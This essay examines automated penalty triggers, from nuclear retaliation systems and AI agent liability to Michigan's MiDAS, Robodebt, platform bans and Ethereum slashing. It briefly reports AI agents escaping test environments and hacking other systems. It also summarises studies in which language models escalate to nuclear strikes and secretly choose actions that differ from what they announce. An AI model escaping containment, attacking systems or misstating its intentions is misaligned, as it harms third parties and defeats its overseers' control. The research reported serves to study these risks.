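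The agreement requires roughly what the president does in the film, and the notification is close to what Schelling proposed in 1960. The agreement does not commit countries to excusing an unauthorised explosion, so each still has a reason to control its forces. The victim's leaders can still decide how to respond, with information they would otherwise lack. But such a warning helps only if somebody can still call off the retaliation.

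### Who answers for an AI agent

In 2026 a similar question arose about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. European law may not cover the incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research.

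An agent can exceed its instructions, as Ripper did, but nobody can put it on trial or collect damages from it. If developers could avoid liability by showing that they had not intended the act, victims might have nobody to claim from unless a customer had been using the agent or the developer had been careless.

The SAFE AI Act, an American discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None of the three proposals is law.

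The draft resolves the dilemma as Article 7 does, and the argument for strict liability is stronger here than for nuclear retaliation. Outsiders would find it hard to prove what a developer intended, so an excuse for unintended acts would be easy to abuse. A developer also chooses how to contain its agents during tests and can pay for better containment. If the penalty is money, a court can match it to the damage and order a refund after a mistake.

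Strict liability would still have weaknesses. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of damages gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than that. Who the principal is also becomes less clear when a customer directs the agent or a thief has stolen the model. A competitor might try to trick an agent into causing harm so that the agent's developer would have to pay.

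Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents publicly. If every disclosed incident automatically brought a large fine, developers would have a reason to hide the next one. A court could instead reduce the damages, though not to zero, for a developer that promptly warned the victims and helped them secure their systems.

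## Automatic penalties in use: benefits, accounts and blockchains

Welfare agencies, online platforms and a blockchain have automatically penalized large numbers of people. Reviewers and judges have since counted some of the mistakes, which nobody can do for a doomsday machine.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find and punish people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how it worked:

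1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what each claimant had told the agency.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If no answer came within 14 days, or 10 days for people who had chosen electronic messages, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.
4. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
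5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

MiDAS used the mismatch as a proxy for an overpayment and the claimant's silence as a proxy for intent. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether anyone had meant to deceive.

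People had many reasons not to answer, and failing to read one's mail is very weak evidence of fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, and the agency posted her questionnaire to an online account the following year. She did not reply, and later admitted deleting the agency's emails. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires went to an address she had left, though she knew she was supposed to keep her address up to date. She admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and the agency billed her for $9,355 in benefits and $22,702 in penalties.

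The questionnaire also did not tell people that silence would count as fraud. The agency's consultants, CSG, had advised it to make clear that replying was mandatory and to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. The agency did neither. By Alexander's notice principle, the penalty was unfair even to some people who had broken the rules, because nobody had warned them what would trigger it.

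### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan measured the errors by reopening old cases. An early review of some of the cases found that the system was wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which cover 62,784 cases in which people were penalized for fraud and did not appeal.

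| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency therefore withdrew about 70 percent of the fraud findings it reviewed. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was much better at detecting overpayments than fraud, which carried the heavy penalty.

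In other cases, the overpayment itself was doubtful. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her $500 a week for all thirteen weeks, so she appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that this averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in a batch of 14,454 cases that had involved staff. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice by then.

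The reversal rate is an imperfect measure of error. The agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, so the agency probably cleared some people who had cheated. But it was also reviewing its own decisions, and may have upheld some that an outsider would have reversed.

The lower rate for cases with an investigator is also hard to interpret, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and staff often used the same decision rules as the computer. Under those rules, examiners had to find fraud if the claimant had not replied.

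A federal lawsuit against agency officials exposed the wider pattern. Individual appeals had been a poor way to detect it, because many people first heard of the accusation after the appeal deadline. In the settlement, the state agreed to stop collecting these debts and to review the findings. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Grant Bauserman appealed on time, but the agency, which had billed him for $19,910, took his tax refund while his protest was pending. Three months later it concluded that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had concealed nothing. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people in his position could sue the state for damages. The case ended in a $20 million settlement, which received final court approval in January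 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, compared with almost 50,000 whose cases the review had covered.

Cahoo and three others had less success against two of the agency's supervisors. In 2023, the federal appeals court gave the supervisors immunity because the four had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

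### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its government ran a scheme, publicly known as Robodebt, that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing tax records with what recipients had declared. The tax records gave annual income, but entitlement to benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. When a recipient could not explain a difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

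Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no earnings while on the benefit. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, she appears to have been overpaid $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in all. A 10 percent penalty would add $227.50. This is roughly what happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months before she began studying. Her court case later helped to end the scheme.

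Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and welfare recipients seldom have them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme and summarised the results on the website Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5 and 10 percent of parents. The assumption of steady earnings was therefore almost always false. These figures do not give the share of debts that were wrong, because a person's income can vary without ever rising high enough to affect the benefit.

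The government had compared the same records for years without causing this trouble. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an officer to examine the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those that seemed most likely to reveal a large overpayment. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes with payslips from five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

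Here too, failing to respond counted against recipients. In 2015 pilot tests, only about 40 percent of people contacted the agency. Some of the others never received the letter, did not understand what they had to do, or thought their dealings with the agency were long past. None of these reasons suggests that they owed money. If correctly paid recipients were as likely to stay silent as overpaid ones, silence was not evidence of an overpayment.

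Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, notes that in 2009–10 about 25.5 percent of mismatches disappeared once a recipient or employer supplied more information. The government originally planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches. At the same rate, about 221,000 of them would have involved no overpayment. The true number was probably higher, since officers had previously picked the most suspicious files. Yet the number of cases rose from 20,000 a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week.

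### What Robodebt cost and why it lasted

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), in which the judge called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

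Averaging alone could not legally prove a debt, so every debt based only on averaging was legally invalid. The government refunded or cancelled all the debts that relied on averaging without working out what each person had really owed, so nobody knows how many were factually wrong. The share was below 100 percent, because some people had been overpaid. One group in the settlement consists of recipients whose debts, when officials recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the amounts already collected.

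In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, including a young man who had killed himself, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

One reason was that the department corrected the debts of individuals who challenged them, which helped to conceal a fault that affected every case. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Each time, the department recalculated the debt of the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge could rule on the method.

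Government lawyers had also raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme began, about whether averaging was legal. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. By then, its most senior legal adviser had said that averaging could not prove a debt, and Amato's case was about to succeed.

The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. An expert could have found the flaw in Robodebt's formula without seeing anyone's file.

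Compensation took much longer than the penalties had. A first settlement in 2021 provided $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents supporting a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people had registered for a share. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and some of the bereaved can claim under the settlement. The court expected the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

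### Account bans for child abuse images

Online platforms look for images of child sexual abuse in two main ways. They compare each file's digital fingerprint with those of images that investigators have already identified, and they use machine-learning classifiers, programs trained to recognise new images of the same kind. Fingerprint matching rarely makes mistakes because it requires a known image, but it misses new ones. Classifiers can find those, but their results are guesses about what a picture means, based on what it shows. Google says it uses specialist staff as well as automated technology.

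In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom news reports call Mark, took photographs of his toddler's infected genitals because a nurse asked for them before a video appointment. Two days later, Gizmodo reports, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" and rejected his appeal. The police investigated him for nearly ten months and concluded that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Google still did not restore the account. Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone service.

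EFF, an American digital rights group, describes a similar case in Houston, where the police also cleared the father. In Mark's case, Google employees had looked through his whole photo collection after the software flagged one picture, so people had taken part in the mistake. The picture did show a naked child, but the innocent reason for taking it was in the messages with the clinic, not in the image.

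A correct match can also lead to a penalty for the wrong person. Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used set of AI training images to his Google account without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google suspended his accounts, and he could not get back into them for months. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal. Google's system had correctly detected illegal images in his account, but it could not tell that he did not know they were there.

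These cases became public because the men talked to journalists. The New York Times, which first reported Mark's story in 2022, found that Google had disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in the previous year. If one in a thousand of those bans was a mistake, about 270 people would have been in Mark's position. The real rate is unknown and would be very difficult for outsiders to measure, because possessing the images is a crime and they cannot lawfully check a sample.

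Complaints about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, grew in 2025. In July, the BBC reported that Meta had banned some users for child sexual exploitation and restored their accounts only after the BBC asked about them. More than 27,000 people had signed a petition about mistaken bans on Meta's platforms. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. The petition can't show how many bans were wrong, since anyone can sign it, including users who were rightly banned. The restored accounts are better evidence that Meta banned people by mistake and that its appeals process failed to correct this.

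### Ethereum: an offence that proves itself

Ethereum, a blockchain, has the most precisely defined trigger in large-scale use. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a central authority. On Ethereum, participants called validators each deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. They take turns proposing new blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks belong in the record. If they could vote for two conflicting versions of the record without risk, somebody might spend the same money in both.

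Ethereum therefore destroys part of the deposit of any validator that signs contradictory messages. This is called slashing, and there are three offences:

1. A validator proposes two different blocks for the same 12-second slot.
2. It casts two different votes for the same epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes.
3. It casts one vote that surrounds another.

The third offence is casting two votes, one of which surrounds the other. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the record, its source, to a later one, its target. One vote surrounds another if its source is earlier and its target is later. For example, a vote from epoch 10 to epoch 15 surrounds a vote from epoch 11 to epoch 14. A validator that casts both has in effect ignored its own earlier vote.

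The proof consists of the two signed messages. Anyone who finds them can pass them to a validator, which puts them in a block and earns a small reward. Every computer on the network then checks the signatures and compares the numbers. Only somebody with the accused validator's secret key could have produced the signatures, so the proof doesn't rely on a witness or sensor that could be wrong. The network can still miss an offence if nobody notices both messages.

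### A penalty that grows with the number of offenders

Slashing has two main parts. The first is an immediate penalty, which an upgrade in May 2025 cut from 1/32 of the deposit to 1/4,096. For a deposit of 32 ether, it fell from 1 ether to about 0.008. The second comes about 18 days later and depends on how many other validators the network has slashed at around the same time. If *D* is the validator's deposit and *x* is the share of all deposits belonging to validators slashed in the 36 days around the offence, the second penalty is:

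*D* × 3*x*, up to a maximum of *D*

| Share of all deposits slashed | Second penalty | Loss from 32 ether |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 |

The network also expels the validator, which pays small charges for missed votes until it can withdraw the rest of its deposit.

The factor of three comes from a result that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, and Virgil Griffith proved in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017). A version of the record becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If two conflicting versions both become final, their votes add up to at least four thirds of the deposits, so validators with at least one third must have voted for both and committed the second or third offence by doing so. Validators who attack the network this way therefore lose everything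 they deposited, while a validator that offends alone loses very little.

The formula uses the number of validators that offend at around the same time as a proxy for intent. One double signature is probably a mistake, but an attack needs many validators acting together. Similar reasoning might have led the Soviet leaders to dismiss a single missile as an accident. This inference can fail when many validators share a fault. If a bug made a popular program sign twice, thousands of honest operators would offend at once, and the formula would penalise them as if they had conspired. The designers accept this partly because the risk gives operators a reason to use different programs and data centres.

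### Who makes the mistakes and who pays

Slashing is rare. Press reports in September 2025 put the total since December 2020 at fewer than 500 validators, when more than a million were active. The blockchain records every slashing but not why the validator signed twice, so any estimate of the share due to mistakes depends on what the operators say afterwards.

In the cases operators have explained, the cause is nearly always a mistake. Typically, an operator moves a validator to a new machine or sets up a spare, and both machines sign with the same key. In February 2021 the network slashed 75 validators belonging to the company Staked, which blamed a fault in its own set-up. On September 10, 2025 it slashed about 40 validators connected with SSV Network, a service that divides a validator's key among several operators. SSV said its own system had worked correctly and traced the double signing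 to operators, mainly to maintenance work at a company called Ankr. An attacker would also have reason to claim a mistake, but groups this small could not have rewritten the record.

Many depositors do not run validators themselves. Lido, the largest service for such depositors, pools their ether and pays professional operators to run validators. When an operator signs twice, the penalty comes out of the depositors' money. In October 2023, 20 validators run by Launchnodes, one of Lido's operators, were slashed because of an error in its systems. Launchnodes promised to repay Lido's depositors for the loss.

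The trigger identifies a key, as a speed camera identifies a number plate, and the penalty comes out of the deposit behind that key. Depositors therefore answer for the operator they chose, like a principal under strict liability. They can protect themselves by contract, and some services require operators to put up their own money, which covers losses first. But a small depositor in a large pool has little say over how an operator runs its machines. A thief who steals a signing key can also get a deposit slashed, but cannot withdraw the money because that requires a separate key.

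### Why the designers ignore intent

The designers' main argument for ignoring intent is that the network cannot observe it. If the rules excused mistakes, attackers would claim their attacks were mistakes, as a government might blame a rogue officer for an attack it had ordered. Two contradictory votes also do the same damage to the record whether they are deliberate or accidental.

The argument is stronger because operators can avoid the offence easily and at little expense. Standard software records what a validator has signed and blocks any conflicting signature. An operator who is unsure whether another machine is running can leave the validator switched off. A validator that misses votes loses roughly what it would have earned in that time, which is very little for a few hours. Everyone who makes a deposit can also read the exact rule beforehand. This is close to Alexander's fair gamble,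 and the penalty for an isolated mistake is now tiny.

None of this would have justified ignoring intent in Michigan. The law there reserved the heavy penalty for people who deliberately misled the agency, so a system that could not assess intent could not detect the offence. Claimants needed the benefits and had not chosen to put money at risk. Their penalty for an honest mistake could be four times the overpayment, whereas an Ethereum validator that makes an isolated mistake immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit.

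### What a precise trigger cures

| System | What the trigger observed | What it inferred | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | A wage mismatch and no satisfactory reply | Deliberate fraud | 85% of findings by computer alone reversed |
| Robodebt | Annual income and no accepted explanation | Too much benefit in particular fortnights | Averaging unlawful as sole proof; factual error rate unknown |
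| Google's image detection | An image that looked like abuse or matched a known one | An offence by the account holder | Individual cases; rate unknown |
| Ethereum slashing | Two contradictory signatures from one key | That the key's deposit should pay | No known false proofs, but most explained cases were mistakes |

Slashing avoids most false alarms because its trigger detects the offence directly. The three other systems started from true information, such as a figure in a tax record, but drew the wrong conclusions from it. More accurate wage data would have made little difference to MiDAS's findings about intent, and a sharper photograph would not have helped Mark.

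Another advantage of slashing is that the evidence is public, so anyone can recheck a penalty within minutes without permission from whoever imposed it. Robodebt's victims could not see how the department had calculated their debts, and the decisions that exposed the error stayed unpublished. A welfare agency could publish its formula and show each person the calculation, though it could not put people's earnings on a public blockchain.

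Precision did not protect Lido's depositors, who lost money through someone else's error even though the proof was perfect. Nor does it make a rule fair. If Michigan's legislature had made it an offence to leave a questionnaire unanswered for 14 days, with the same penalties of two to four times any overpayment, MiDAS could have detected that offence almost perfectly. Mendyk would still have owed $22,702 for not answering letters sent to a house where she no longer lived, and reviewers would have counted her case as correct.

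## Adding judgement: vetoes, delays and AI

To prevent a result like Mendyk's, someone must be able to see that the rule has gone wrong and stop the penalty. But offenders who know that someone can stop the penalty may hope to be let off. The size of the penalty largely determines how much judgement a designer can add before the threat stops deterring them.

### How likely punishment has to be

Let *G* be what an attacker gains from an attack, *L* what it loses if punished, and *p* the chance of punishment it expects. The attack is worth *G* − *pL* to it on average, so the threat deters if:

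*pL* > *G*

If *L* is 100 times *G*, a chance of punishment just above 1 percent is enough to deter. With these numbers, Soviet leaders hoping for Schelling's "one more chance" would have to be about 99 percent sure of getting it.

The table shows how much room this leaves for a veto, assuming that the trigger detects 90 percent of offences.

| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of punishment needed | Share of detected offenders a veto could spare |
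|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% | Up to 98.9% |
| 10 times | 10% | Up to 88.9% |
| 2 times | 50% | Up to 44.4% |
| 1.2 times | 83% | Up to 7.4% |

A veto weakens deterrence least where the penalty is catastrophic, which is also where a mistake does the most harm. When the penalty is a small fine, a veto can more easily undo deterrence. If speeding is worth $30 to a driver and the fine is $100, the chance of paying must exceed 30 percent to deter them. Cameras that catch 40 percent of speeders would deter this driver, but if reviewers let off a third of the people caught, the chance of paying would fall to about 27 percent, which is too low.

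The condition assumes that the attacker has a rough idea of the odds and takes small chances of disaster seriously. A leader who treats 1 percent as zero will attack anyway. The attacker can also choose an ambiguous form of attack that an official is likely to excuse. If the chance of punishment averages 5 percent, it might be 20 percent for an open missile strike and almost zero for a disguised one.

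As with Green and Porter's firms, only the extra risk that an offence brings can deter. If an attacker's leaders think they have a 30 percent chance of being destroyed if they don't attack and a 30.5 percent chance if they do, the difference is too small to deter them even if *L* is 100 times *G*.

The survey by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that people do not simply follow the formula. The British members of Parliament put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 percent if Putin made the decision and 39.1 percent if a computer did. Both figures are far above 1 percent, but on average the politicians leaned towards using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. They may have thought that abandoning an ally would be even worse, or answered more boldly than they would act in a real crisis.

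The politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when a computer would respond, although they thought a nuclear response hardly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates for a computer, or found it easier to justify backing down from one. Keeping a person in charge may therefore make a threat less effective even if its target considers it just as likely to be carried out.

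### The argument from lack of time

Mercy can lower the chance of punishment, and so can the risk that leaders are dead or run out of time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that new weapons were increasing this risk. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six.

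They suggested that the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry one out. Unlike Perimeter, which was meant for when leaders could no longer command, this system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack. The president would still exercise judgement, but only before knowing what the attack looked like, which raises the same difficulties as writing rules for unforeseen cases.

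Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
- It could station weapons close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time and a reason to negotiate.

They were less committed to automation than their title suggests. They warned that AI has failed many times and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars, and said that choosing between the options was not their main concern. O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue".

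The deterrence condition favours their first alternative. An attacker facing a penalty 100 times its gain must be nearly certain of preventing retaliation, and mobile missiles and submarines at sea make that very hard. Lowther and McGiffin object that this policy means accepting many American deaths before responding, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. It would mainly save American weapons from destruction, and mobile weapons can survive without a hasty decision.

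### What a veto adds

A veto improves a trigger only if the person holding it stops a larger share of false alarms than of real ones. The single sensor in the earlier example gave 99 real alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 years. An official who stopped 90 percent of the false alarms and 20 percent of the real ones would let through about 79 real and 100 false, raising the share of real alarms from 9 to 44 percent. An official who decided by tossing a coin would let through about half of each kind, so the share would stay at 9 percent.

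Requiring a second official of the same quality to agree would raise the share to about 86 percent if the two judged independently. Their judgements are not independent if both are looking at the same faulty screen.

A mistaken Soviet alert order in the mid-1970s is an unusually good test of whether people resist a machine. Only one of about thirty command centres obeyed it. According to Podvig, the order apparently went to every level of the missile forces, and the centre that obeyed was in charge of a single division.

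About 97 percent of the centres resisted the order, but how the vetoes are arranged matters as much as how reliable each one is. If each of thirty centres can act alone and has a 1 in 30 chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one obeys is about 64 percent. If two particular centres must both agree, the chance falls to 1 in 900. The order was also only for an alert; officers might have been more careful with a launch order, or more afraid to disobey it, and the incident does not show how many would have refused a genuine one.

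Better equipment may make officers less suspicious because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop questioning its conclusions. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

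Knowing a little about AI may make the problem worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither experiment tested missile officers, who have more training and far more to fear from a mistake. But the Soviet officers were sceptical because they had worked with bad machines, and officers who have only worked with good ones may not be.

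People can also bias a machine with their own fears and then take its output as confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. An official who compared VRYAN's warning with the same data would have provided almost no independent check.

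A veto is useful only if the person using it has evidence that the machine has not already processed. The American officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had such evidence in the original sensor readings. Michigan's investigators, who often applied the computer's own decision rules, added much less.

### Waiting before acting

A delay gives people time to find that evidence. In the late 1960s, a Soviet government commission had to settle a bitter dispute between missile designers, known as the "small civil war". It recommended that the country absorb an attack before retaliating. The planners had considered launching on warning and rejected it.

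This policy required missiles and communications that could survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, but believed that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders therefore did not have to launch their missiles at once to keep the ability to retaliate. Kalashnikov's estimate that only 2 percent of missiles could be launched after an attack shows how much depended on the communication links.

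Waiting also made false alarms less dangerous. In March 1979, for example, the Soviet warning system treated an American missile path used for calibration as a real attack, but nobody activated the retaliation procedure. If the policy is to wait for explosions before retaliating, such an error can do only limited damage, even if nobody spots it for half an hour.

Waiting exposes the country to the first attacks, and the people who should decide may die. In ordinary law enforcement, delay gives offenders time to hide their money, and a penalty that is years away may deter impatient people less.

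The designer must also decide what happens if nobody acts before the time runs out. Michigan's system treated people who didn't reply as guilty, so its 14-day wait protected only those who read their messages. If the penalty is instead cancelled unless an official confirms it, people who miss their messages are protected too, but offenders escape whenever the office falls behind.

### Reversible penalties, steps and appeals

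A delay before an automated penalty matters less if people can undo the penalty afterwards. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, too fast for anyone to step in, but the market recovered. Delay matters more when the penalty is bombing a city, because that can't be undone.

A designer can use this by automating a small, reversible first step and leaving the severe one to people. Suppose a rule confiscates $50 million from a company caught in a $5 million fraud. The trigger catches 60 percent of frauds and wrongly accuses 1 percent of honest companies. If confiscation is automatic, a dishonest company expects to lose $30 million and an honest one $500,000.

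The trigger could instead only freeze the money for a month, which costs the company $2 million, and leave confiscation to a court. If the court confiscates the money from 80 percent of guilty companies and 10 percent of innocent ones, a dishonest company's expected loss is $25.2 million, still five times what it could gain. An honest company's expected loss falls to $70,000. Adding the hearing reduces the expected loss by 16 percent for a dishonest company and by 86 percent for an honest one.

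Penalties can also rise with each offence. Repeated violations are better evidence of intent than a single one, which may be an accident, so a light first penalty limits the harm of early mistakes. This approach suits repeated offences such as speeding much better than a surprise nuclear strike, because an attacker that needs only one attack will never face the later penalties.

Appeals leave more of the work to the accused. If one in ten wrongly punished people appeals, and nine in ten of those win, appeals undo only 9 percent of the mistakes. Appeals may also leave the cause of the mistakes in place, as successful appeals against Robodebt did. Suspending the penalty during an appeal lets offenders delay it by appealing, but enforcing it may leave innocent people without their money for months.

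Officials can supplement appeals by checking cases that nobody has contested. If Michigan's agency had re-examined a random sample of 100 fraud findings that its computer made alone, it would have estimated the 85 percent reversal rate to within about 7 percentage points. It could have done this in the first few weeks.

### An interpreter in place of a list

Each of these safeguards needs people, who are slow and expensive and may be dead by the time a decision is due. An AI system might be an alternative if it could apply a rule according to its purpose. Kahn's criminal code could then state the purpose of its rule on Soviet soldiers in West Berlin instead of listing every exception, and the system could recognise that the guards at a war memorial were not an invasion.

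Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give an AI to a contract that leaves things out. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense supply the unwritten terms. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill gaps in the same way. A fixed trigger lacks this ability. An AI added to supply judgement would need it, but the paper does not show that anyone can reliably build it.

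An interpreter would also have to keep to its purpose after the people who set it up were gone. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would make this technically feasible. Such AI could preserve detailed specifications of many different values without loss. Institutions built on it could then, with high probability, competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

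If they are right, a government could leave behind a judge that understood what the government had wanted and could apply it to events nobody had imagined. That would be much better than a list, and the judge would be harder to bribe or frighten than a human successor. But the argument is only about what is feasible. A machine that faithfully preserved a bad purpose would be worse than one that wore out, and Kahn's complaint about control would apply to it more strongly. The designers would also need to know that the system had learned the purpose they meant, without being able to test it on real nuclear wars.

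An AI interpreter could give fairer warning than a vague standard, because anyone unsure whether an act was forbidden could ask a copy of the system beforehand. But an attacker could also use a copy to try thousands of variations until it found one that the system excused. Keeping the system secret would prevent this, but would leave everyone else guessing what was forbidden.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

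Researchers have not tested an AI as the interpreter of a nuclear trigger, but several have asked language models to make or recommend decisions in invented crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios.

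All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, even when no conflict had begun. Nuclear attacks were rare in the four models that had been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, chose them about 7 percent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

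A few words of instruction can change such results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and its nuclear attacks to zero. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, and someone could probably make a model more aggressive with another fifty words of instruction.

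*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more capable models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

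At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

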